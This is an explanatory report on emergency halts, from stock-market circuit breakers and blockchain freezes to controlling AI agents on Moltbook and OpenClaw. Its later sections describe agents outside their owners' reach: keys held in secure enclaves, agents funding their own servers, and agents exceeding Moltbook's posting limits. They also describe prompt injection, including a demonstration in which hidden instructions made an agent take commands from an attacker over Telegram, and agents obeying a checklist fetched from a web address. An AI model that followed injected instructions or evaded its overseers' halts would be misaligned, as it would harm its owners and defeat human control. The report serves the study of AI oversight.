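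Most algorithms reach an exchange through a broker. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, also requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders beyond preset financial limits. European Union rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately, at every exchange they use.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest share traders in the United States, showed in 2012 why a firm needs its own way to halt trading. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician missed one of eight servers when Knight was installing new software. The old code on that server included a function that Knight had not used since 2003, and the new software reused the signal that activated it.

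When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, it produced over four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue within days, and merged with a competitor the following year.

Knight's staff had no procedure for this situation. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

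The market-wide circuit breaker didn't help because Knight's errors pushed some shares up and others down without moving the index much. An exchange can detect trouble in a market, but the firm is better placed to notice that its own program has gone wrong. The purchasing agents' spending limits are a similar safeguard if the payment software enforces them. They would stop an agent from ordering far too much cardboard, but they wouldn't prevent a boycott, because every agent spends less than usual during one.

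### How later halts performed

On 24 August 2015 the S&P 500 opened about 5% down, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt, but the limits on single securities produced 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and ETFs that day. Traders value an ETF from the prices of the shares it holds, so the pauses that protected individual securities also made the ETFs that held them harder to price. With some shares paused or not yet open, traders were reluctant to bid, and several large ETFs fell much further than the shares they held.

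China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if it fell 7%. Both limits were reached on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to news and contributed to volatility.

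The US market-wide rules had their first real test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Trading was halted four times that month, each time after the market fell 7%. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, gives the time of each halt.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
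| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The halts worked very well mechanically. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly each time, although the exchanges had to void about 5,000 options trades that still went through. This took a lot of preparation. The exchanges rehearsed market-wide halts several times a year, and on each of the four days they opened a conference call with regulators and clearing houses before the market reached the limit.

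The benefit of the halts is less certain. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC agreed that they had caused no harm but considered the evidence on calming "not conclusive". On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, said the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

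Unlike in 2010, traders had a good reason to sell, and that reason, the pandemic, remained after the 15-minute halt. A short pause helps most when a feedback loop is causing the trouble, because the loop may not restart. It helps much less when traders have a lasting reason to act as they did.

### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt may also cause the fall that the halt is meant to contain, which economists call the magnet effect. Investors who expect trading to stop soon may sell now for fear of being unable to sell later, and enough such sales will trigger the halt.

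Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, an approaching halt makes shares riskier to hold, because their owners won't be able to react to news. Prices must then fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. In E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020, the researchers found that volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as the index approached a limit, as the model predicted. However, all three also tend to rise in falling markets when no halt is near, so it is hard to tell how much the breaker added.

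Other evidence is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwanese and Korean shares, and one that found US Treasury bond futures prices reversing near the limit instead. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) analysed mainland Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011 and found that trading calmed down before prices reached the daily limits.

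The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the stock exchanges' trade group, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the market halts of March 2020. Its members run circuit breakers and have an interest in defending them, though the WFE also found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts, as Investment Executive reported.

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing two rules. A limit on one share still lets investors sell others, and in some markets they can keep trading that share within the limit. A market-wide halt stops almost all trading. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) suggests that the two can compound each other. It studied a small group of shares rising towards their upper limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits grew six-fold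 when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

The magnet effect is therefore plausible, particularly for market-wide halts with tight limits, but it has not been established as a general rule. Chen recommends setting wider limits where prices normally move more, and looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt triggered by volatility, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

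### A crash with no common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges had no shared circuit breaker on 10 October 2025, when Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and prices fell sharply. Many traders had borrowed to make larger bets. When such a bet loses too much, the exchange's software automatically closes it by selling the trader's holdings, which pushes the price down and can force more bets to close. Within about a day, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of these bets.

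Each exchange followed its own rules. Some ran short of buyers and also closed profitable positions to cover the losses on the other side. If one exchange had paused alone, its customers would have been unable to react while prices moved elsewhere. Operators can sometimes halt the blockchains they maintain, which are the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, but much of this trading took place in the exchanges' private accounts.

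A common halt might have slowed the forced sales, but nobody had the authority to call one. It might not have prevented the crash, since the tariff threat was real news, as the pandemic had been.

### What a breaker for AI agents would measure

Crashes could be worse if the traders were AI agents that all reacted in the same way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) estimates that 400 agents running on a model that sells when prices fall would deepen a crash the size of 2010's from 9.2% to 17.3%, even if no one attacked or tampered with them.

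The same danger exists outside share trading. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a market, such as household energy, in which agents shop for their owners. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a very large number of agents switch to it at once. Overwhelmed, the supplier raises its price, and the agents all move to the next one. The paper proposes monitoring how many agents switch at the same time, and slowing or pausing them when the number gets too high. It also suggests, as Perez does, a compulsory delay before an agent's decision takes effect.

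*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a broader list of things to measure, including sudden increases in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The response would come in steps, from higher fees or slower connections for particular agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. Normal operation would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

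These measures suit a feedback loop like the one in the energy market, but not the purchasing agents' boycott. A breaker that responds to a surge in transactions would not trip when orders disappeared. If it did, it would stop purchases from the supplier that was running out of money. After a pause, the agents would still have a reason to wait for lower prices.

Choosing the limits would also be hard. US regulators changed theirs repeatedly over 24 years, even though they had a single index and a long history of prices. Nobody has a comparable record of normal behaviour among AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents to stop them from exploiting it. This might weaken any magnet effect, but agents could probably infer the limits after a few halts, and their owners would have a fair claim to know when their purchases might freeze.

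Restarting a halted system needs as much thought as stopping it. The CME could reopen trading with an auction because an order binds no one until it is executed. An AI agent paused halfway through a task, however, may already have paid one supplier and passed part of the work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track delegated work wherever it goes and to have a safe way of resuming it.

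Some harm would happen too quickly for any of these measures to stop it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that only prevention beforehand, not monitoring or intervention while agents are running, can lower the probability of an irreversible system-wide event. Their proof assumes that no check can intercept the irreversible action itself. Where that assumption holds, they are right that a circuit breaker is the wrong tool. They recommend limiting how many institutions depend on the same AI model. A compulsory delay before payments settle would make it possible to intercept some actions, so the proof would not apply to them.

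### Who would run it, and agents that trade elsewhere

The obvious candidate to halt the agents is the operator of the marketplace where they meet, which can pause it much as the CME paused the E-mini. But a marketplace that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. US exchanges avoid this problem because they all follow the same rule, which a regulator can enforce. Reid and colleagues likewise assign the circuit breaker to a framework that the participating organisations have agreed on, but agents on the open internet have no such framework.

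*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes building the marketplace first and then admitting agents on conditions, such as a registered identity. It also discusses how far to separate this market from the human economy so that a crash among agents would not spread. Complete separation would make the market useless, since agents are valuable only if they can affect the outside world. The researchers expect that, by default, an unplanned agent economy will emerge that is closely connected to everything else, and no single party can change that.

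Even a well-run marketplace can pause only its own activity. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, and orders could go to venues with even fewer buyers. An AI agent has more alternatives than a trading algorithm. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which hidden instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. They recommend restricting each agent to an approved list of services, which its owner would have to impose.

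The purchasing agents would not even need a new connection, since they buy directly from suppliers and there is no exchange to close. A circuit breaker could cover them only if enough suppliers agreed to sell through a common marketplace and the agents could not get the same cardboard for less elsewhere.

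## Blockchains: halts that need the agreement of independent operators

Many computers keep identical copies of a blockchain's ledger, and their operators decide together what to add, so no single company can pause it the way the CME paused the E-mini. After large thefts, operators have sometimes halted a chain or frozen particular accounts on it. Stock-exchange circuit breakers are automatic, but these halts required someone to notice the theft and persuade independent operators to act. Halting AI agents that belong to many owners would probably require the same.

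### Why a third of the votes can stop a chain

People spend money on a blockchain by signing a transaction with a private key, a secret number that works rather like a password. Validators, the operators whose computers help decide which transactions to accept, collect transactions into blocks and vote on each block. Cosmos' *What is CometBFT* describes software, used by many blockchains, in which validators take turns proposing a block and all of them vote on it in two rounds. The block joins the record only if more than two-thirds vote for it in both rounds.

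With 100 equal validators, a block therefore needs 67 votes. If 34 validators withhold theirs, only 66 are left and the chain stops. They can do this just by switching off their machines.

The threshold is high to prevent fraud. Any two groups of 67 validators out of 100 have at least 34 members in common, so two contradictory blocks could both pass only if at least 34 validators voted for both, which honest validators never do. The high threshold also makes the chain easy to stop. Cosmos' *The 4 Classes of Faults on Mainnet* calls this favouring safety over liveness, meaning the ability to keep running. A stopped chain resumes when enough validators return, or when the others agree to remove the missing ones manually.

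A validator's voting power usually depends on its stake, the coins it has deposited or that other holders have entrusted to it. Three validators with 12% of the stake each could together stop a chain without anyone else's help.

Some chains let validators refuse transactions more selectively. On the Sui blockchain, validators also vote on individual transactions inside a block, according to Sui's *Consensus*. Validators with over a third of the stake can block one account while everyone else's payments go through. Taking money out of that account without its holder's signature is much harder, because validators with more than two-thirds of the stake must run software with changed rules.

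The one-third rule is weaker on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, where a minority can cause a serious delay but not a permanent halt. If a third of the stake stops voting, new blocks still appear but cannot become final. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* explains that the absent validators then gradually lose their deposits until they hold less than a third of the stake and the others can finalise blocks again.

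### Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft

In 2016, miners did the job on Ethereum that validators do now. They competed to add blocks by using computing power, and miners who together held a majority of that power decided which blocks counted. Many Ethereum users had put money into The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically.

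On 17 June 2016, an attacker found that The DAO's contract would pay out again before it had recorded the previous payment, and drained over 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, announced the theft the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) and proposed freezing the money. He could only ask miners to install the necessary software, and they were free to refuse. The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about 27 days. This was in effect the compulsory delay that Perez proposes for AI agents, and without it the ether would have been gone before anyone could freeze it.

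The first attempt was a freeze that never took effect. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) gave miners about six days to vote on it by adjusting a technical setting in the blocks they produced. Four days later, *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) warned that the freezing software let anyone make miners run computations without paying, which could crowd out legitimate transactions.

The developers turned to a hard fork, a change of rules that splits the chain unless everyone adopts it. The fork would move the ether to a new contract from which The DAO's investors could reclaim it. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single organisation could make the decision. He let a vote among ether holders set the default in Geth, the software he helped develop. More than 85% of the votes favoured the fork, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, but holders of only about 5% of all ether took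 part.

The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners followed it. This amount was larger than the theft because it included ether that friendly hackers had taken from The DAO to keep it safe. Fortune (2016) described their effort as essentially stealing the money back. Investors had already reclaimed about 4.5 million ether when Buterin wrote.

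The miners who refused kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both chains. That included the thief, whose coins on the old chain nobody had touched. The reversal applied only to people who accepted the new rules, and anyone who disagreed could keep using the old chain.

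Ethereum Classic (2016) objected to blacklisting any account and to changing a record that Ethereum's founders had advertised as safe from interference. It also complained that the developers had called the holders' vote unofficial before relying on it. The developers also hadn't prevented people from copying a transaction made on one chain onto the other, and exchanges and users lost coins as a result.

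### The BNB Chain halt

BNB Chain, which is closely linked to the crypto exchange Binance, took hours to halt instead of weeks. On 6 October 2022, a thief used a forged proof to get 2 million BNB from a bridge, a service for moving coins between blockchains. Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance* put their value at $566 million.

The chain's team contacted its validators one by one. According to BNB Chain (2022), reaching all 26 active validators, who were in different time zones, delayed the halt. It is a little unclear who gave the order. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, wrote that "we have asked all validators" to suspend the chain (Fortune, 2022). He also said he had been asleep and that the chain had already stopped when he woke, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that tracks failures in the crypto industry. Both statements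 could be true if "we" meant the developers.

The halt stopped every user's transactions, including the thief's. The chain resumed at about 06:40 UTC on 7 October, after roughly eight hours (CoinDesk, 2022). The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* cites the security company SlowMist's finding that $127 million had moved to other blockchains while nearly $429 million was still on BNB Chain. The halt therefore trapped about 77% of the money, but the validators could not control the rest.

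Before restarting, validators installed software that rejected transactions from the thief's addresses. In its announcement that day, BNB Chain still promised a vote on whether to freeze the stolen funds. An upgrade on 12 October repaired the bridge, according to Nansen's *BNB Chain’s Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained*.

Narek Gevorgyan, who runs a crypto portfolio software company, told Forkast that the team had handled the theft well but had also revealed a single point of failure. Forkast contrasted the chain with Ethereum, which had over 440,000 validators. That comparison exaggerates the difference. Each Ethereum validator represented a deposit of 32 ether, and one company could run thousands of them, so anyone planning a halt would need to count operators rather than validators.

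### The Cetus freeze on Sui

Sui's validators froze stolen money without stopping the chain. On 22 May 2025, an attacker exploited faulty arithmetic in Cetus, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. Cetus said the fault let the attacker get credit for a huge deposit after putting in very few tokens. The loss was about $223 million, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*.

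The same day, validators coordinating with the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, began to ignore transactions from two of the attacker's addresses. Validators with over a third of the stake took part (Cryptonews, *Sui Foundation stays neutral as $162m hack recovery goes to vote*, 2025). This froze $162 million, though about $60 million had already left the chain.

They could act this quickly because Sui's software already had a deny list, a file in which each validator can enter addresses to ignore. A commentator who posts as 0x_Todd, in remarks reprinted after Haotian's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, pointed out that without the list, Cetus would have had to call 113 validators one by one and would have been too late. The commentator also argued that the list made Sui centralised, because most validators would simply adopt whatever entries the Foundation sent them.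 The Foundation told Blockworks that it could not block addresses or control validators. Both may be right, since validators might find the Foundation's recommendations very hard to refuse even if it cannot give them orders.

Returning the money required changing the rules. Mysten Labs, the company that created Sui, proposed software that would let chosen transactions skip the signature check, but withdrew it within hours after users objected. Cetus then asked for a vote. Under the terms in Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident*, votes were weighted by stake, the Foundation's own stake did not count, and validators with more than half the stake had to take part.

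Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and under 1% voted no, according to The Defiant. The vote closed on 29 May, a week after the theft. The money went to an account with six keys. Cetus, the Foundation and an outside auditor held two each, and any payment needed four. The Foundation was not fully neutral, though, because it was also lending Cetus money to repay customers.

Marc Zeller, who led governance work at the lending service Aave, said Aave would never operate on Sui. David Rodriguez, an adviser at Blockworks, called it a slippery slope to censor transactions because an outside application had failed.

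### Tornado Cash, a program without an owner

The US government had far more trouble with Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money comes from. Users deposit coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving mathematically that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change the main contracts, so no one could switch them off.

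In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use. GitHub removed the developers' code, the project's website went offline, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze the USDC held in the listed contracts. Use fell sharply, but the contracts kept accepting deposits from anyone who contacted them directly.

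Many Ethereum block producers also began leaving out transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. At the peak, in November 2022, nearly 80% of new blocks came through intermediaries that filtered out these transactions. A far smaller share would have been enough for a freeze on Sui, but on Ethereum the filtering caused only a delay, because any producer willing to include a transaction could do so when its turn came. If 80% of producers refuse a transaction, it waits five blocks on average, or about a minute, since Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds.

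Blocking Tornado Cash completely would have required most validators to reject any block that contained one of its transactions. They could also have emptied the contracts with a hard fork, as in 2016. So although nobody could change the code alone, Ethereum's operators could have overridden it together, but they chose not to.

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that contracts that nobody can own, change or keep others from using are not property. The ruling did not protect contracts that someone can still change, and it did not clear the developers. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, a New York jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering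 and breaking sanctions.

### AI agents that hold their own money

An AI agent can have a blockchain account without a bank's approval, because all it needs is a private key. Usually the owner has a copy of the key and can empty the account at any time. Some developers have removed that option. In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and a team from Flashbots, a firm that works on Ethereum, released an agent with its own Ethereum account and X profile, set up so that they could not log in themselves.

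Such designs use a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted even from the machine's owner. The agent's program generates the key inside the enclave and never reveals it. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program that is running, so outsiders can check that the developer has not left a way in.

In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from current enclaves using equipment that cost under $1,000. A host might therefore be able to recover a key that the agent's creator cannot.

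Even a well-protected agent depends on other parties. A blockchain is far too slow and expensive to run a large AI model, so the agent's program and model have to run on ordinary servers.

| Who intervenes | What they can cut off | What the agent may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | Payments from known addresses on their own chain | Its program, other addresses and money on other chains |
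| Host | The program and its enclave | Its money, and any copy elsewhere that has the key |
| Model provider | Answers from the provider's models | Its key, and access to other providers or an open-weight model |
| Exchange | Conversion into ordinary money, and coins deposited there | Coins in its own account, for sellers that accept them |
| Issuer of a digital dollar | That issuer's tokens at any address | Other currencies, such as ether |

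The last row shows the closest thing to an off switch for an agent's money, because an issuer such as Circle can freeze its own tokens without any validator's agreement. An agent can guard against this by holding ether instead, but its budget then rises and falls with ether's price.

Money also lets an agent pay its own bills, whereas abandoned software often stops because nobody pays them. An agent with $10,000 whose server and model cost $200 a month can run for just over four years after its owner disappears. If the host closes its account, a copy elsewhere that has the key could rent a new server.

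The methods used in the three blockchain cases would be hard to apply to a network of such agents. In each case, operators knew which accounts held the stolen money, and on Sui there were only two such accounts. If the purchasing agents paid for cardboard from their own blockchain accounts, validators would have to find thousands of addresses, and each agent could create new ones for free. Validators could instead halt the entire chain, but that would also stop everyone else from using it. A freeze, like a spending limit, would do nothing about the boycott.

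### Whether an emergency halt is also a tool of censorship

Validators who can freeze a thief's account can also freeze any other account. Cosmos lists censorship as a fault that can occur once a group controls more than a third of the votes, which is also enough to halt a chain. Critics of the Sui freeze worried about whose account would be frozen next, and that regulators could demand similar freezes now that they knew freezes worked.

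Defenders of the freeze call it an emergency brake. In Bitcoinist's *SUI’s $220 Million Crypto Hack Fuels Centralization Backlash*, Nefarii.sui, who teaches people about Sui, says the freeze is for extreme cases only and needs broad agreement among validators. On this view, a public vote makes a halt accountable because people can see who supported it and move their stake to other validators.

The reply is stronger for returning money than for freezing it. Sui's validators froze the accounts without a vote, then voted publicly a few days later on returning the money. BNB Chain also halted first and promised votes afterwards. Only Ethereum voted before it acted, and it had time to do so because The DAO's rules kept the money from being moved. A freeze can also be hard to see. Each Sui validator keeps its deny list in a file on its own machine, and Cosmos notes that validators who censor by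 withholding votes cannot be identified, while those who vote for two conflicting blocks can.

Voting by stake also favours people with more money, and the holder of a frozen account gets no hearing. This caused little difficulty with stolen money, because hardly anyone doubted the theft. It would matter much more with AI agents whose owners considered the agents' behaviour legitimate. If agents held enough coins, they or their owners could use them to vote against a halt.

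A network can also decide in advance who may act in an emergency. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council of 12 elected members, nine of whom must approve any emergency action. In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, two days after a theft from the service KelpDAO (Miller, 2026, *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit*). This arrangement is probably better when there is no time for a vote, since the members are known and voters can replace them. Because the members are known, a government that wants an account frozen can also approach them directly.

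## Moltbook and OpenClaw: agents of many owners on one platform

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. A small team ran it and could shut it down without a vote or council. But the team could not switch off the agents themselves, because they belonged to thousands of different people and many ran on their owners' computers.

### A program on the owner's machine

Most agents on Moltbook use OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began it in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs continuously on the owner's computer and connects to at least 15 messaging services, so the owner can text it a request. It can run commands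 or use a web browser to carry out the request. It keeps its memory on the same computer, and there is no central server between it and its owner.

The owner also chooses the model. OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, and with open-weight models that run on the owner's machine. It gains new abilities through skills, which are files of instructions for particular tasks. Owners share them through a public directory, ClawHub, which listed more than 5,700 skills in February 2026.

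Steinberger could not switch off the copies people had installed. He could change later versions, but the licence lets anyone keep, alter and redistribute the code.

Outsiders could reach some of the agents. Weidener and colleagues cite a security company that found over 15,200 OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet by a default setting, and a flaw that let attackers run commands on an owner's computer after a single click. In principle, someone could have used such weaknesses to stop agents, but only by breaking into strangers' computers, which the FBI needed warrants to do when it deleted PlugX.

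### How an agent joins, and what it keeps fetching

Moltbook looks like Reddit, with comments, votes and posts sorted into communities. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had an AI assistant write all the code.

A screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's blog shows how agents initially joined Moltbook. The owner sent the agent one line asking it to read a file on Moltbook's website and follow the instructions. The agent registered itself and sent back a link, and the owner confirmed ownership by posting a message on X. Each registered agent had an API key, a credential it presented whenever it posted.

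The file also instructed the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, the list of tasks that OpenClaw carries out at regular intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that at each visit the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it. The agent checked the feed and perhaps commented or wrote a post. Visits were due every four hours until 5 February and every 30 minutes after that. Because the agents downloaded the checklist again at each visit, Moltbook could change what they did by editing one file.

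Moltbook was therefore not purely leaderless, because its operator, unlike that of an ordinary message board, could send instructions to every agent that still visited. The bots in GameOver Zeus checked for the botmasters' signature, but Moltbook's agents followed whatever text they found at a web address, so anyone who took over that address could have instructed them too.

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how well this worked by comparing the agents' behaviour before and after each of six changes to Moltbook's instruction files, which they found in archived copies. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Posts fell from about 33,900 to 17,600 a day, though the study covers only four days after the change. Advice outside the checklist had little effect. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions,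 yet 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

The researchers conclude that hard limits work on agents and gentle guidance does not. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the study had no control group and Moltbook was changing quickly. For example, after Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main community on 14 February, such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, so total posts there must have fallen by about 80%. That overall decline alone would have cut cryptocurrency posts to about 4,700 a day.

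Agents also got past some of the limits. From 8 February, the rules allowed new agents three posts in their first 24 hours, but new agents averaged 3.57 on their first day. On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before a post became visible, and loosened its rules on following other agents. Daily posts rose by 160% in the following week, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled.

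None of the six changes was an order to stop. The checklist could clearly reach the agents, but it is unknown how many would have obeyed such an order.

### How many agents, and how many people

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within three days of opening. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reported about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per person. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli describing the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so one person could create any number of accounts with a simple program. People could also post directly by sending the same kind of request an agent would send.

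Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 Moltbook accounts that posted between 27 January and 9 March, and 106,916 X accounts linked to agents. All but eight of those X accounts had exactly one agent, so the researchers conclude that there were no bot farms.

The January version of Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) allowed each X account to claim only one agent, so the figures would look the same even if one person had used a hundred X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers. The number of separate people is probably well below 107,000, but these data don't show how far below.

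Most accounts were also short-lived. Of those that posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had been inactive for more than two days when the study ended. Automated strings for creating cryptocurrency tokens, rather than conversation, made up 64.1% of posts in the main community, equivalent to roughly two-fifths of all posts on Moltbook.

It is also hard to know how much of the content people dictated. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* suggests that owners' instructions ranged from "post about whatever you want" to exact text, and argues that people can't have dictated everything because there were too many comments too quickly. That is right, but speed doesn't prove that a model was involved. One of the busiest accounts acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which looks like a script. People also staged a famous post in which an agent seemed to urge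 others to invent a secret language, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

By June 2026 Moltbook listed about 2.9 million registered agents, and 206,839 of them had a verified human owner. The verified figure is more useful, although it includes agents that no longer visit.

### The exposed database

On 31 January, three days after the launch, 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of any agent's account on Moltbook. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* describes the cause, which the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found. Moltbook's public web pages contained a key to its database. Publishing such a key is normally safe because rules in the database limit what each visitor may see, but Moltbook had not set any.

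Wiz found the same flaw independently. Its researchers could read the API keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of those conversations, agents had shared keys to OpenAI accounts.

They could also edit any post, which was arguably worse because agents read posts and may follow instructions hidden in them, an attack known as prompt injection. Weidener and colleagues cite a study that found 506 such attacks on Moltbook in its first three days. An attacker with database access could have rewritten a post that thousands of agents were already reading, rather than having to attract readers to a new one.

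Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the tables containing the agents' keys at 23:29, blocked editing of posts at 00:44 and closed the last gaps at 01:00, a little over three hours after the first message. It also took the site offline temporarily and reset every agent's key. Wiz's log has no entry for the outage, so its length is unclear.

Taking the site offline interrupted the agents' contact with one another but did not halt them. An OpenClaw agent that could not reach Moltbook still had access to its owner's files and messaging accounts and could continue its other tasks. Resetting Moltbook's keys also did not cancel the leaked OpenAI keys, which only OpenAI or the account holders could do.

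### What changed under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined its AI division. The Next Web reported that Meta was interested in Moltbook as an "always-on directory" of agents.

Moltbook published new terms of service within days. Digital Today reported that the new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents did, whereas the January terms had made the agents responsible for their own posts. According to Claw Times, Moltbook also cancelled every API key created before the update. Owners had to accept the new terms and pass a check for human users to restore their agents' access.

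This measure was stronger than the January repairs. One operator revoked the credentials of every agent at once, and no agent could regain access without a person's help. Agents whose owners had forgotten about them would stay locked out of Moltbook, though they might keep running and trying to log in. An operator could use the same method after an emergency halt, readmitting only agents whose owners asked.

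Moltbook is still running, but it has almost stopped growing. Its count of verified agents rose by fewer than 2,000 between late April and early June. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and announced that a non-profit foundation would take over OpenClaw. The foundation released version 2.0 in August, which still does not automatically isolate untrusted code from the rest of the owner's computer.

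### Whether the agents policed one another

Some early observers thought Moltbook's members discouraged harmful behaviour among themselves, which would make outside intervention necessary less often. DW quoted the technology writer Azeem Azhar, who wrote that "moderation norms crystallize" there without anyone having scripted them.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They flagged the 18.4% of posts that contained a word or phrase from a list of instructions and commands, such as "run", "must" and "how to". They then sorted the comments by keyword, counting phrases such as "unsafe" and "don't do this" as enforcement of norms. Such warnings made up a larger share of replies to flagged posts than of replies to other posts, while endorsements made up a slightly smaller share.

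The method is crude. The word list includes "do" and "use", so it flags harmless advice as well as dangerous instructions, and the score does not measure risk. Posts about running commands are also more likely to concern security, so commenters may use a word like "unsafe" without warning anyone.

Zerhoudi and colleagues analyzed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that Moltbook looked like a social network but did not function as one. In their data, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of the interactions between pairs of agents went both ways, compared with at least 22% on the human platforms they cite. They found no evidence that agents enforced norms. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received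 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because warnings can be more common in replies to instructions than elsewhere and still be too rare to deter anyone. Zerhoudi and colleagues may also have missed some warnings. Their software for detecting disagreement, trained on human debates and social media, found it in only 0.01% of cases, which suggests that it overlooked politely worded objections. The warnings may not have been spontaneous either, because Moltbook's instruction files advised agents to correct wrong posts.

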